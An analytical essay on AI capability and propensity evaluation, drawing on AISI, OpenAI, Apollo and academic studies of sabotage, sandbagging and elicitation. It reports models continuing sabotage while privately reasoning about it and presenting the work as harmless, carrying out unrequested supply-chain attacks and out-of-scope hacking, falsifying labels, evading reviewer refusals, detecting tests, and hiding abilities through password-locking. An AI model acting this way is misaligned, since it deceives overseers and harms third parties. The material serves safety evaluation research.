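In April 2026, AISI tested four of Anthropic's Claude models for sabotage of AI safety research, an unwanted strategy that takes considerable skill. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, each model worked as a research agent inside a fictional AI company. Some of the 297 scenarios involved research that threatened the continued operation of the model doing it. The testers found no spontaneous sabotage. Automated graders flagged a few cases, but people who read the transcripts attributed them to grader errors.

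This zero result has the usual ambiguity, which a second test partly removes. AISI had a separate model begin a sabotage attempt. AISI then cut off the record at various points and gave it to the tested model as that model's own earlier work. The tested model could report and correct the problem, or continue the sabotage.

Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, it reasoned privately about sabotage while presenting the work as harmless. The figure was 5–8% for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and AISI does not know why they differ.

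These few successes show that three of the four models can take part in sabotage once a plan exists, so a complete inability doesn't explain why they never did it spontaneously. They may still have been unable to devise a plan of their own, and AISI counted whether models continued the sabotage, not whether it would have worked. Opus 4.7 had no such success, but it would be odd if a newer model had lost a skill that Opus 4.6 had, so unwillingness or suspicion is the likelier explanation. All four models may have been suspicious, since they could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to.

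It is also unclear whether the continuation test revealed an inclination or created one, just as elicitation may teach a model an ability rather than reveal it. Language models learn to continue whatever text they receive, so a history full of sabotage may make a model more likely to sabotage. AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how continuing sabotage relates to starting it.

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), another AISI study, addressed this problem with 11 environments in which a model could do something that people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that picks out messages for a chief executive could hide a message recommending that the company stop using the assistant. In another, a spam filter could mark a security alert about AI as junk. These actions take little skill, so inability is a poor explanation when a model doesn't take them.

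In the first versions of their tests, the researchers typically saw no misbehaviour. They had to keep changing the environments until some appeared, just as people testing for ability keep trying new prompts. But if researchers search long enough, they may find an input that gets a model to do almost anything, and they will have learned more about how odd inputs affect the model than about its inclinations.

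Järviniemi and colleagues explain how researchers can wrongly conclude that a model misbehaved to protect itself. Suppose researchers threaten a model with shutdown, see no misbehaviour, and adjust the scenario until the model misbehaves. Then they remove the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes rarer. Because they had tuned every other detail to work with the threat in place, almost any change would have made misbehaviour rarer, whether or not the model was protecting itself.

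To reduce this risk, they tested their adjustments on randomly chosen models and combinations of conditions, and studied how much each condition changed the rate of misbehaviour instead of relying on the rate itself. They varied 12 factors across 23 models and collected more than 600,000 samples. Six factors were strategic, meaning they affected what the model stood to gain. These included a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and people's wishes. The other six included the date, the amount of irrelevant text, and instructions to act independently or to avoid misaligned behaviour. The two groups of factors explained the models' behaviour about equally well.

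A record of good behaviour can depend as much on the wording of the instructions as on the incentive to break them. One elicited case of misbehaviour proves that the model will misbehave in some situation, but it doesn't show how similar that situation is to those that will arise in use.

### Did GPT-5.6 Sol try less or succeed less?

On 28 September 2026, AISI published the results of a test in which skill and willingness are hard to separate. The test concerned supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people's programs depend on. The agents had a difficult hacking exercise to solve, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Nobody had asked them to attack outsiders. The setting was simulated, with other language models producing the responses to the agents' actions.

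GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The filters that normally block such activity were off.

OpenAI's system card, published three weeks earlier, has lower figures from AISI's testing of Astra. Astra attacked in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the stated scope of the exercise didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the scope ruled it out more explicitly. These figures presumably come from different runs or a different version of the test, so they shouldn't be pooled with the 29.2%, but they show that a clearer rule greatly reduced the attacks.

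The 29.2% and 6.3% figures are completion rates, and a completion rate is the attempt rate multiplied by the success rate per attempt. Sol must have tried in at least 6.3% of runs, but it could have tried in far more and failed, so its lower completion rate doesn't show that it is the better-behaved model.

There is some evidence that Astra did try more often. AISI said, as quoted by Help Net Security, that Astra engaged in a range of attack activities at a higher rate than both older models, and these activities include more than finished attacks. But an unskilled agent may give up before it does anything a reviewer would count. Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, which suggests that it is a much weaker hacker than Astra, though breaking into a company network is a different task from a supply-chain attack.

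OpenAI's own claims point the other way from AISI's result. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company writes that its alignment evaluations show Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The system card contains several of the comparisons behind this. Here they are beside AISI's figure, in rough order of how much skill the misconduct takes:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
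|---|---|---|
| Falsified data labels | 36% | 0.17% |
| Tried to get round an automated reviewer's refusal | 5% | None |
| Pressed on past a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside the task | 55.4% | None |
| Completed a supply-chain attack in simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The first row comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Either model can write a false label, so skill can't explain the gap between 36 of 100 runs and 17 of 10,000. The fourth row, a honeypot test, is more like AISI's test. OpenAI gave the models some of the hardest problems in a hacking benchmark and left an easier route to the answer in nearby infrastructure that the models had no permission to attack. Attacking that infrastructure still took about as much work as solving one of the benchmark's easier problems. Sol was both willing and able to make a substantial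 attempt more than half the time.

Sol does more of the easy kinds of misconduct, and Astra does more of the hardest kind. We would expect this if Sol were more willing than Astra but less able. In that case, lack of ability would be much of the reason Sol's rate is only 6.3%, and Astra, the newer model, would complete more attacks because it is better at them, even though its restraint has improved.

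Another explanation also fits the figures, because the tests differ in more than difficulty. In AISI's simulation, Astra frequently checked first whether an attack was allowed, and an automatic response left the decision to Astra. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it recognized the reply as automated. Sol never asked. Some of Astra's attacks may therefore reflect a poor understanding of who can authorize what, which the tests of warnings and refusals would hardly measure.

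Astra also often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and it sometimes identified real inaccuracies. If it attacked only when it had correctly worked out that no one would be hurt, the 29.2% means much less for real life. But in past incidents, models from other companies wrongly decided that parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then acted outside their limits.

The simulation also makes skill harder to measure, because language models produce the outside world's responses and so determine whether a step in the attack works. A completed attack shows that Astra chose the strategy and pursued it in a way that another model treated as plausible, but it is weaker evidence that the attack would have succeeded against real software.

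OpenAI's claim and AISI's result can both be true, because a model can break rules less often on average but more often in one situation. The average depends on the mix of tests. When OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks, its monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, so Astra seems to cause serious problems about half as often in everyday work. But one completed supply-chain attack could do more damage than many retried commands, so someone worried about rare disasters should give AISI's test more weight than it would get in an average.

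A successful elicitation can make inability a less likely explanation for a model's behaviour elsewhere. Astra never attacked the two planted targets in the honeypot test, which on its own could mean that it was unable to. But Astra has taken over a much harder network, from a favourable starting point, and solved 1.3% of the very hard problems OpenAI set it, so inability is difficult to believe. It may instead have held back, failed to notice the targets, or suspected a trap. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other tasks. Apollo Research was similarly cautious about its own low figures because Astra had voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one.

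No comparable success is available for Sol. AISI could get one by putting Sol back into the same simulation, asking it outright to carry out the attack, and counting how often it succeeds. Suppose that Sol succeeds about as often when it tries the attack unasked. If it succeeded in nine attempts out of ten, its 6.3% success rate in the original runs would mean that it had tried in only about 7% of them. If it succeeded in one attempt out of ten, it must have tried in about 63% of the original runs, and a more skilled model with the same inclinations would complete the attack in most runs.

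## Whether diminishing returns reveal a ceiling

Testers whose elicitation fails still know how performance changed as they put in more effort. If each round added less than the one before, they may be able to estimate where the gains would end. This point is the ceiling, C\*, which they never observe directly.

Suppose an agent completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks when it can use one million tokens on each. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that language models read and write, and a common measure of how much computing an agent uses.) The testers double the budget three times, and the score rises to 52%, 58% and 61%, gains of 12, 6 and 3 points. If the gains keep halving, all future doublings together will add another 3 points, so the ceiling is about 64%. If an extreme strategy requires 80%, the testers can then conclude that no budget would get the agent there by this method.

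Some evidence supports curves of this shape. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reports that performance commonly improves predictably as a model gets more computing time, and then the returns diminish. It finds the same pattern in METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task a model can complete and has no built-in maximum. *EdgeBench* (2026) describes work that fits S-shaped curves to small training runs and uses them to predict the results of larger ones. If that also worked for elicitation, testers could forecast the result of a large trial from a few small ones.

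But returns can diminish without approaching a ceiling. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. Going from 10 million tokens to 20 million takes ten times as many extra tokens as going from 1 million to 2 million, for about the same gain, so each extra token adds less. Yet the curve never flattens when plotted against doublings. Testers looking for a ceiling need to find a plateau, where even another doubling adds almost nothing.

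### What AISI found when it raised the limits

The most thorough evidence on plateaus comes from AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests of up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. The main experiment ran six models on five of the benchmarks. Three of the models were from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The paper also includes earlier AISI results from two hacking tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which an agent proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

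In the main experiment, each run could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. When an agent's working memory filled up, the software replaced the older part with a summary so the agent could continue. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. The researchers ran each task five times under each condition and scored each run by its best answer.

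The table shows the average gains from raising the usual budget to the highest one tested. The fourth column gives the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budget ranges differ in size.

| Benchmark | Budget, in tokens | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase | Models still improving at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 | Mostly the newer ones |
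| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 | One without feedback, two with it |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 | All six |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 | Mixed |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 | None |

The evidence of a plateau is much stronger for HealthBench than for TerminalBench. HealthBench's score rose by only 0.3 points when the budget grew more than 600-fold. TerminalBench's gain of 1.3 points was also small, but its budget grew by less than 40%.

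McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule for deciding which curves were still rising. They measured the slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y(cap) is the score at the largest budget and y(cap/2) is the score at half of it. Dividing by log10(2) (about 0.301) converts the gain from doubling the budget into *g*, the gain per tenfold increase. They counted a curve as having reached a plateau if *g* was below 1 point. A gain of 0.3 points in the last doubling gives a *g* of 0.3/0.301, or almost exactly 1 point.

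SWE-Bench Pro's average gain is right at the 0.3% cutoff, and its models split without much of a pattern. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 counted as still improving both with and without feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 only without it, and Claude Opus 4.6 only with it. Each curve rests on 500 runs, so the cutoff equals 1.5 runs, and a second success during the last doubling was enough to change a curve from flat to rising. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, or 60 runs per curve, so a single late success could make a model look as if it was improving quickly.

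The hacking tests gave clearer results. All ten models that tried the capture-the-flag puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. In related tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular, models first solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones had, so the point where an older model plateaus is a poor guide to where a newer one will.

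The problem is worse for a single long strategy, where performance can stay at zero over a wide range of budgets before it rises. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones, which would take an expert roughly 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. Testers who counted only completed attacks would have recorded no successes at any smaller budget. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week-long task takes billions. An agent that fails at a month-long deception on a budget of 50 million tokens therefore probably lacked tokens rather than skill.

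Counting completed steps helps show whether an agent has reached a plateau, since an agent that gets further with each doubling of tokens has not. On The Last Ones, three of the five models were still completing more steps at 100 million tokens. The other two had levelled off, apparently for different reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to lack the skill to go further, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

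### Why the curves went flat

Some of the flatness in the main experiment comes from the way AISI ran it. To avoid wasting tokens, the software ended a run when an agent gave three answers in a row that meant the same thing. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92.1% of the runs without feedback ended this way. With feedback, 68.7% ended in a correct answer, 31.0% ended in repetition, and 0.3% used all 30 million tokens. The curve is flat between 16 and 30 million tokens largely because so few agents were still working. It shows what the agents did when left to themselves, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could have done with the unused tokens.

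HealthBench illustrates this even better. All six models reached a plateau within 16,000 tokens, yet dividing the same total of 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts raised the share of tasks on which a model's best answer reached a set standard from 50.1% to 78.4%. McFadyen and colleagues checked that this gain didn't come from an unreliable grader. The models could give better answers, but they were more likely to find them by starting again than by continuing.

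Starting again isn't always better. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gave agents 100 million tokens for a packing puzzle, and three medium-length sessions beat both one long session and ten short ones. They beat the long session by 264 points on Elo, the rating system used in chess, which corresponds to winning about 82% of the time. A tester who tried only the long session or only the ten short ones would have underestimated the agent.

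Whether returns appear to diminish also depends on the scale. *When Agents Slow Down* proves that if an agent makes independent attempts and keeps the best, its Elo rating rises linearly with the logarithm of the computing used. To see why, suppose one team submits the best of ten attempts and another submits a single attempt. Each of the eleven attempts is equally likely to be the best, so the first team's odds of winning are ten to one, and each tenfold increase in the odds adds 400 Elo points. This holds even when all the attempts are nearly perfect and the winning margin is tiny. An Elo curve can therefore keep climbing after the agent's work has almost stopped improving. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* reports that Elo does stop rising in practice, which could happen if later attempts repeat earlier ones or tie with them.

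The feedback an agent receives can also change where its performance plateaus. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models resubmit answers added 25.2 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when they were not. An agent trying to break into a server usually gets this kind of feedback, because it can tell whether it has gained access. An agent trying to win the trust of a company's staff over several months gets slower feedback that is harder to interpret, so a plateau in one of these settings is weak evidence of a plateau in the other.

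McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple agent software throughout and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They warn that even where the curve is flat, other tools or other ways of dividing the budget may produce further gains.

### Estimating what nobody has found yet

Software testers have faced a version of the sceptic's problem for decades. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it misbehave. If it runs for a week and finds no security hole, the program may still have one. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) cites an older argument that no amount of unsuccessful fuzzing justifies any confidence that a program is free of holes, but he thought testers could do better by borrowing from ecology.

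Ecologists who collect insects in a rain forest never catch every species. But if they have caught many species only once, there are probably many more that they haven't caught at all. If every species has turned up dozens of times, few are likely to be missing. I. J. Good and Alan Turing made this idea precise while breaking codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Their estimate is very simple:

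chance that the next attempt finds something new ≈ number of things seen exactly once / number of attempts

Suppose testers make 200 attempts to get an agent into a replica of a company's network, each time picking at random from a large pool of prompts and tools. The agent gets in 60 times. It uses a stolen password 31 times, an outdated web server 17 times, a badly configured backup 8 times, and four other routes once each. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt will reveal a new route is the number of routes used exactly once divided by the number of attempts, which is 4/200, or 2%. If the testers reach 1,000 attempts and only one route has been used exactly once, the estimate falls to 0.1%.

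Testers who keep drawing methods from the same pool can estimate how often they would come across a new one. This is the best answer so far to the sceptic's remark that there is always another method, though the remark may well be true.

The estimate is least helpful when the agent never succeeds. Then the testers have seen no route exactly once, and the formula gives zero whether they made two attempts or two thousand. They need to know how far off it could be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee for any set of independent attempts. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error after N attempts is no more than

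1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 95% confidence, γ is 0.05. After 200 attempts, the error could be 36 percentage points, which makes the estimate nearly useless. After 10,000, it could still be 5 points. Reducing it to 1 point would take about 260,000 attempts, which would cost $2.6 million at the $10 average that AISI reports for a run of up to 50 million tokens. The guarantee covers the worst case, and the usual error is smaller, but a few dozen failures still can't support much confidence with this method.

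Both the estimate and the guarantee assume that the attempts are independent and come from the same source, so that future attempts resemble past ones. Human testers deliberately break this assumption by reading what went wrong and trying something different. Böhme's results offer some reassurance, because he used a fuzzer that also adapts to what it finds. He ran it on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, and the estimates were reasonably accurate and improved as the fuzzer produced more inputs.

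Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) are more doubtful in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*. They study related estimates of how much of a program's code a fuzzer could ever reach. They argue that the assumptions behind these estimates may not be reasonable for real programs, and that nobody had tested the estimates properly because the true answer for a large program is unknown. They also reject the common practice of treating a plateau as the true maximum, since new behaviour gets exponentially harder to find. Their remedy is to generate artificial programs whose true maximum they know. For real programs, they propose changing how the results are grouped, for example into hours instead of quarter-hours, which should not change a reliable estimate.

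Testers of AI agents could borrow this second check. They might calculate the Good–Turing estimate twice, first counting each prompt as an attempt and then counting each day's work as a single attempt. The two estimates measure slightly different things, so they needn't match, but they should lead to similar forecasts of how many new routes testers will find in the next month. If the forecasts disagree badly, the attempts probably aren't as independent as the method requires.

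Other statistical methods come closer to supporting a claim of restraint. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends Good–Turing from things testers have never seen to things they have seen too rarely to rely on. This is useful because one lucky break-in is not enough to support a claim of restraint. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) uses the statistics of record values to estimate the largest effects that exist from the largest found so far. C\* is also a maximum, so the same mathematics could apply to it, but only for the methods that produced the records.

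Böhme limits the estimates to what lies within the fuzzer's own search space. For security, according to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), this means that the estimated risk holds for an attacker with no more resources and no better tool than the tester has. A better tool has a different search space, and the old attempts give no information about how many new things are in it.

### One model, two scores

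In September 2026 ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks of general reasoning, gave a striking demonstration of this. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of simple puzzle games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, a harness being the software that connects a model to its task. The standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each setting for how much the model reasons:

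| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

If ARC Prize had used only the standard harness, the model's scores would have seemed to be approaching a limit, with gains of 16.2, 4.5 and 3.4 points from medium effort upwards. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off this way as thinking time increases. If each later gain shrank by the same proportion as the last one did, the score would end up at about 73%. This forecast is crude because the steps between effort settings aren't doublings of anything, but a more careful forecast from the same scores would also have missed that the model could score 96.7% with the other harness and no reasoning at all.

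Astra also did better with the Provider Adapter for less money. Its best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for its best run with the standard harness. Switching to the adapter helped far more than further spending on the standard harness would have.

ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the standard harness, which lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. But the higher score is the relevant one for judging whether Astra *could* solve these games.

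Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described how the company's staff found two problems with the test harness by reading through GPT-5.6 Sol's failed games. The harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out each game again from the start. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra point the same way. Testers who see a plateau should read the failures before they conclude that the model has reached its ceiling.

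Changing the harness doesn't always matter this much. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, examined the code of eleven harnesses for programming agents. The smallest has about 100 lines, yet its reported scores on a well-known software repair test are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times larger. These scores come from the developers and cover different models at different times. Barbaste and colleagues also describe an experiment in which another team improved a harness automatically. The improvement came from better tools, memory and connecting software, not from a better system prompt alone. Testers who try a hundred prompts and see no change have therefore learned little about what a new tool would do.

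### Why a model that holds back also reaches a plateau

Even if performance plateaued under every harness, that wouldn't show that the agent lacks the ability. An agent that can't break into a server will fail whether it gets 1 million tokens or 50 million, and so will an agent that can but won't. A flat line at zero is therefore no reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

OpenAI tests whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI ran the test on Astra a thousand more times and the rate stayed at 0%, we would have stronger evidence that Astra behaves well on this test, but we still wouldn't know whether it held back or was unable to go beyond the target. We would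 need a different kind of evidence to tell, such as the networks Astra has taken over when asked to.

A model that deliberately gets only 40% of the questions right will produce a plateau at 40% that looks just like a natural limit. In tests up to 2025, AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence that they did so of their own accord. Researchers can't tell from the curve how often elicitation misses an ability because a model is holding back. They can measure that only when they already know the model has the ability.

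Testers can distinguish the two explanations by varying the kind of effort as well as the amount. If the agent lacks skill, better tools and worked examples may help, while removing its tendency to refuse should change little. If it is holding back, removing the refusals should produce a sudden jump in performance, as it did for the largest coding model that Carleo and colleagues edited. So testers learn more from several short effort curves, one for each kind of effort, than from one long curve. This comparison could still fail for a model that sandbags without ever refusing, because removing refusals would leave its performance unchanged.

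### Using trained skills as an upper bound

People who think that elicitation gaps are small also argue that developers already put enormous effort into bringing out some abilities. Developers use reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The model attempts each problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. After so much training, little hidden ability should remain on tasks of that type. Testers could then cautiously assume that the model would do as well at everything else with equally good elicitation. If it can complete programming tasks that take an expert ten hours but not ones that take a month, they would treat a fraud that would take an expert ten hours as possible and one that would take a month as beyond the model's ability.

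This argument would put an upper bound on the system's ability, which Barnett and Thiergart say tests can't provide. It holds only if the gap on trained tasks really is small and no untrained ability exceeds the trained ones.

The evidence on the first assumption is mixed. The flat curve on SWE-Bench Pro and the success of the 100-line harness both suggest that developers have already brought out most of what models can do in software repair. But all six models were still improving on TerminalBench, which also tests work that developers train for, and all ten were still improving on hacking puzzles, which also have checkable answers. In *More compute, more capability*, AISI estimated that one recent model could complete hacking tasks about 40 minutes long 80% of the time with 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks about 4 hours long with 50 million. A bound taken from the smaller budget would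 have been about six times too low on the tasks that are supposed to set it. Trained skills can serve as a bound only if testers measure them at a budget where the curve has stopped rising.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games are a good test of the second assumption, and they support the argument. OpenAI says Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, yet it originally scored 7.8% on the games. Someone who used its mathematical results as a bound on its ability would have rightly doubted that 7.8% reflected what it could do. The low score puzzled OpenAI's staff for much the same reason, so they looked at the harness.

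One success doesn't make this a general rule, though. Models pick up many skills from the text they learn from, and the ones developers choose to train won't necessarily be the strongest. There is also no common scale for comparing proving a theorem with deceiving a security team. The obvious candidate is the time a skilled person would need, but AISI's check of how that time relates to the computing an agent needs covered only hacking and software tasks.

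For the most capable models, the bound may also be too high to exclude much. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time at the longest tasks in its suite of narrow hacking tasks, even with the smaller budget. The longest task takes a person 12 hours, which is too short to show where these models would start to fail. A bound taken from that test would show only that they can do at least 12 hours of such work.

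The argument is most useful to someone who wants to show that a weaker model is harmless. If the model can't complete an hour's work in the areas where it has had the most training, it very probably can't carry out a strategy that takes a month. How sure testers need to be before they stop looking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The argument doesn't justify praising an agent for restraint, though, because assuming that the agent might be able to carry out a strategy doesn't show that it can.

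## How often elicitation misses an ability that is present

How strongly a failed elicitation suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on the miss rate, the probability that elicitation fails when the ability is present. Testers can't measure this on an ordinary model because they don't know what it can do. Researchers instead measure it on models in which they have hidden an ability themselves. For example, they take a model that programs well, train it to program badly under normal conditions, and give it to testers who don't know how to undo the change. If the testers fail to restore the ability in 3 of 20 such models, their miss rate is 15% for that way of hiding it.

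Testers often recover only part of an ability, so researchers usually report how much of the gap they closed:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − score while hiding) / (full score − score while hiding)

Suppose a model scores 20% while hiding its skill and 80% otherwise, and elicitation raises its score to 65%. Elicitation has then recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or 75%. Whether that counts as a miss depends on *s*, the score that the extreme strategy requires. If *s* is 60%, the testers have learned that the model can carry out the strategy, but if *s* is 70%, they have missed the ability.

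### Password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. The researchers trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. In the programming task, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model without the password gave the kind of answers a 1-billion-parameter model would give. The researchers can use the password to confirm that the skill is still there and measure the full score, but the testers have to work without it.

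The main method they tested was fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples. On tasks that called for long answers, such as programs or worked solutions in mathematics, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because one letter carries much less information than a program. On the task of explaining the fault in a piece of code, training on reference explanations never brought the model up to its full score.

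Demonstrations from a weaker model were less effective. The locked model overtook the weaker one but often stayed well below its own full score, however many examples it was given. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens tests like the ones Anthropic ran on Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, which can be used when nobody can demonstrate a task but the answers can be marked. It recovered most of the hidden skill in programming and in explaining faults. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at the subject that the locked model rarely produced a correct solution for the training to reinforce.

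### Different studies, different miss rates

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods on password-locked models and on a tougher variety, called circuit-broken models, which are further trained so that their internal activity is also scrambled when the password is missing. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), the study found that both prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could in programming. Activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

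Le and colleagues then locked eleven models of their own, with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% of the gap (above 100% means the model did better than it had with the password). Adding random noise to the model's weights, which another team had proposed to disrupt sandbagging, recovered 0% to 3%. One version of steering had failed earlier, but a new version, which sets an internal signal to the value it has when the model answers honestly, recovered 94% to 101%.

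The results were very different on a circuit-broken model they built. The new steering method slightly reduced performance, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19%. Yet the model still had the ability, because it did almost as well as the original when given the password.

A second team reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fine-tuning. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested the two kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*, each in a basic version and one trained to follow instructions. These are the scores after elicitation:

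| Method | Password-locked, basic | Password-locked, instruction-trained | Circuit-broken, basic | Circuit-broken, instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57.0% | 50.3% | 60.8% | 25.4% |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8% | 51.4% | 26.8% | 28.1% |
| Random noise | 15.6% | 15.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 28.2% | 17.8% | 58.4% | 29.4% |

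Niyigaba and colleagues found that fine-tuning did poorly on the password-locked models, where Le and colleagues had found it almost perfect, but did well on one of the circuit-broken models. The number of demonstrations may explain part of the disagreement, since Niyigaba and colleagues used only four in their main comparison, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. Chance also matters, because the 28.2% is an average over five runs whose scores varied widely.

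The same elicitation method can help one model and hurt another. Niyigaba and colleagues used instructions to make ordinary models underperform. Giving the models five worked examples then raised Qwen3-32B's score on a general knowledge test by about 46 points but lowered Mistral-24B's by about 9.

A miss rate also depends on how testers mark the answers. On a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*, the new steering method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's text was incoherent, and an agent that can't write usable text couldn't break into a server. When they counted only coherent answers, the figure fell to 35%.

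The miss rate of fine-tuning depends on the whole procedure, including the number and quality of the demonstrations, and on how the ability was hidden, so quoting it as a single number would be a mistake.

### The auditing games

All these experimenters knew that their models had hidden abilities. Testers in practice don't know whether a model has any, so they can miss a hidden ability or wrongly conclude that a model is holding back. AISI studied both mistakes in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the input contained a trigger. A blue team had to identify which models underperformed. It had 160 person-hours without training the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

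The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging:

| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless, with an odd style of writing | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
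| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

To be right, the team had to give a sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and a harmless model at most 50%, which probably encouraged it to exaggerate. It got one model right before training and two afterwards. After the first round it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Yew was a copy of the team's trusted comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a bigger model to be more capable, so it took Yew's ordinary mistakes for sandbagging.

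Prompting misled the team most. The team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, looking for suspicious jumps in performance, but Cedar improved less than some of the harmless models. Cedar's mistakes didn't reveal that it was holding back either, because the red team had trained it to imitate a weaker model's real mistakes.

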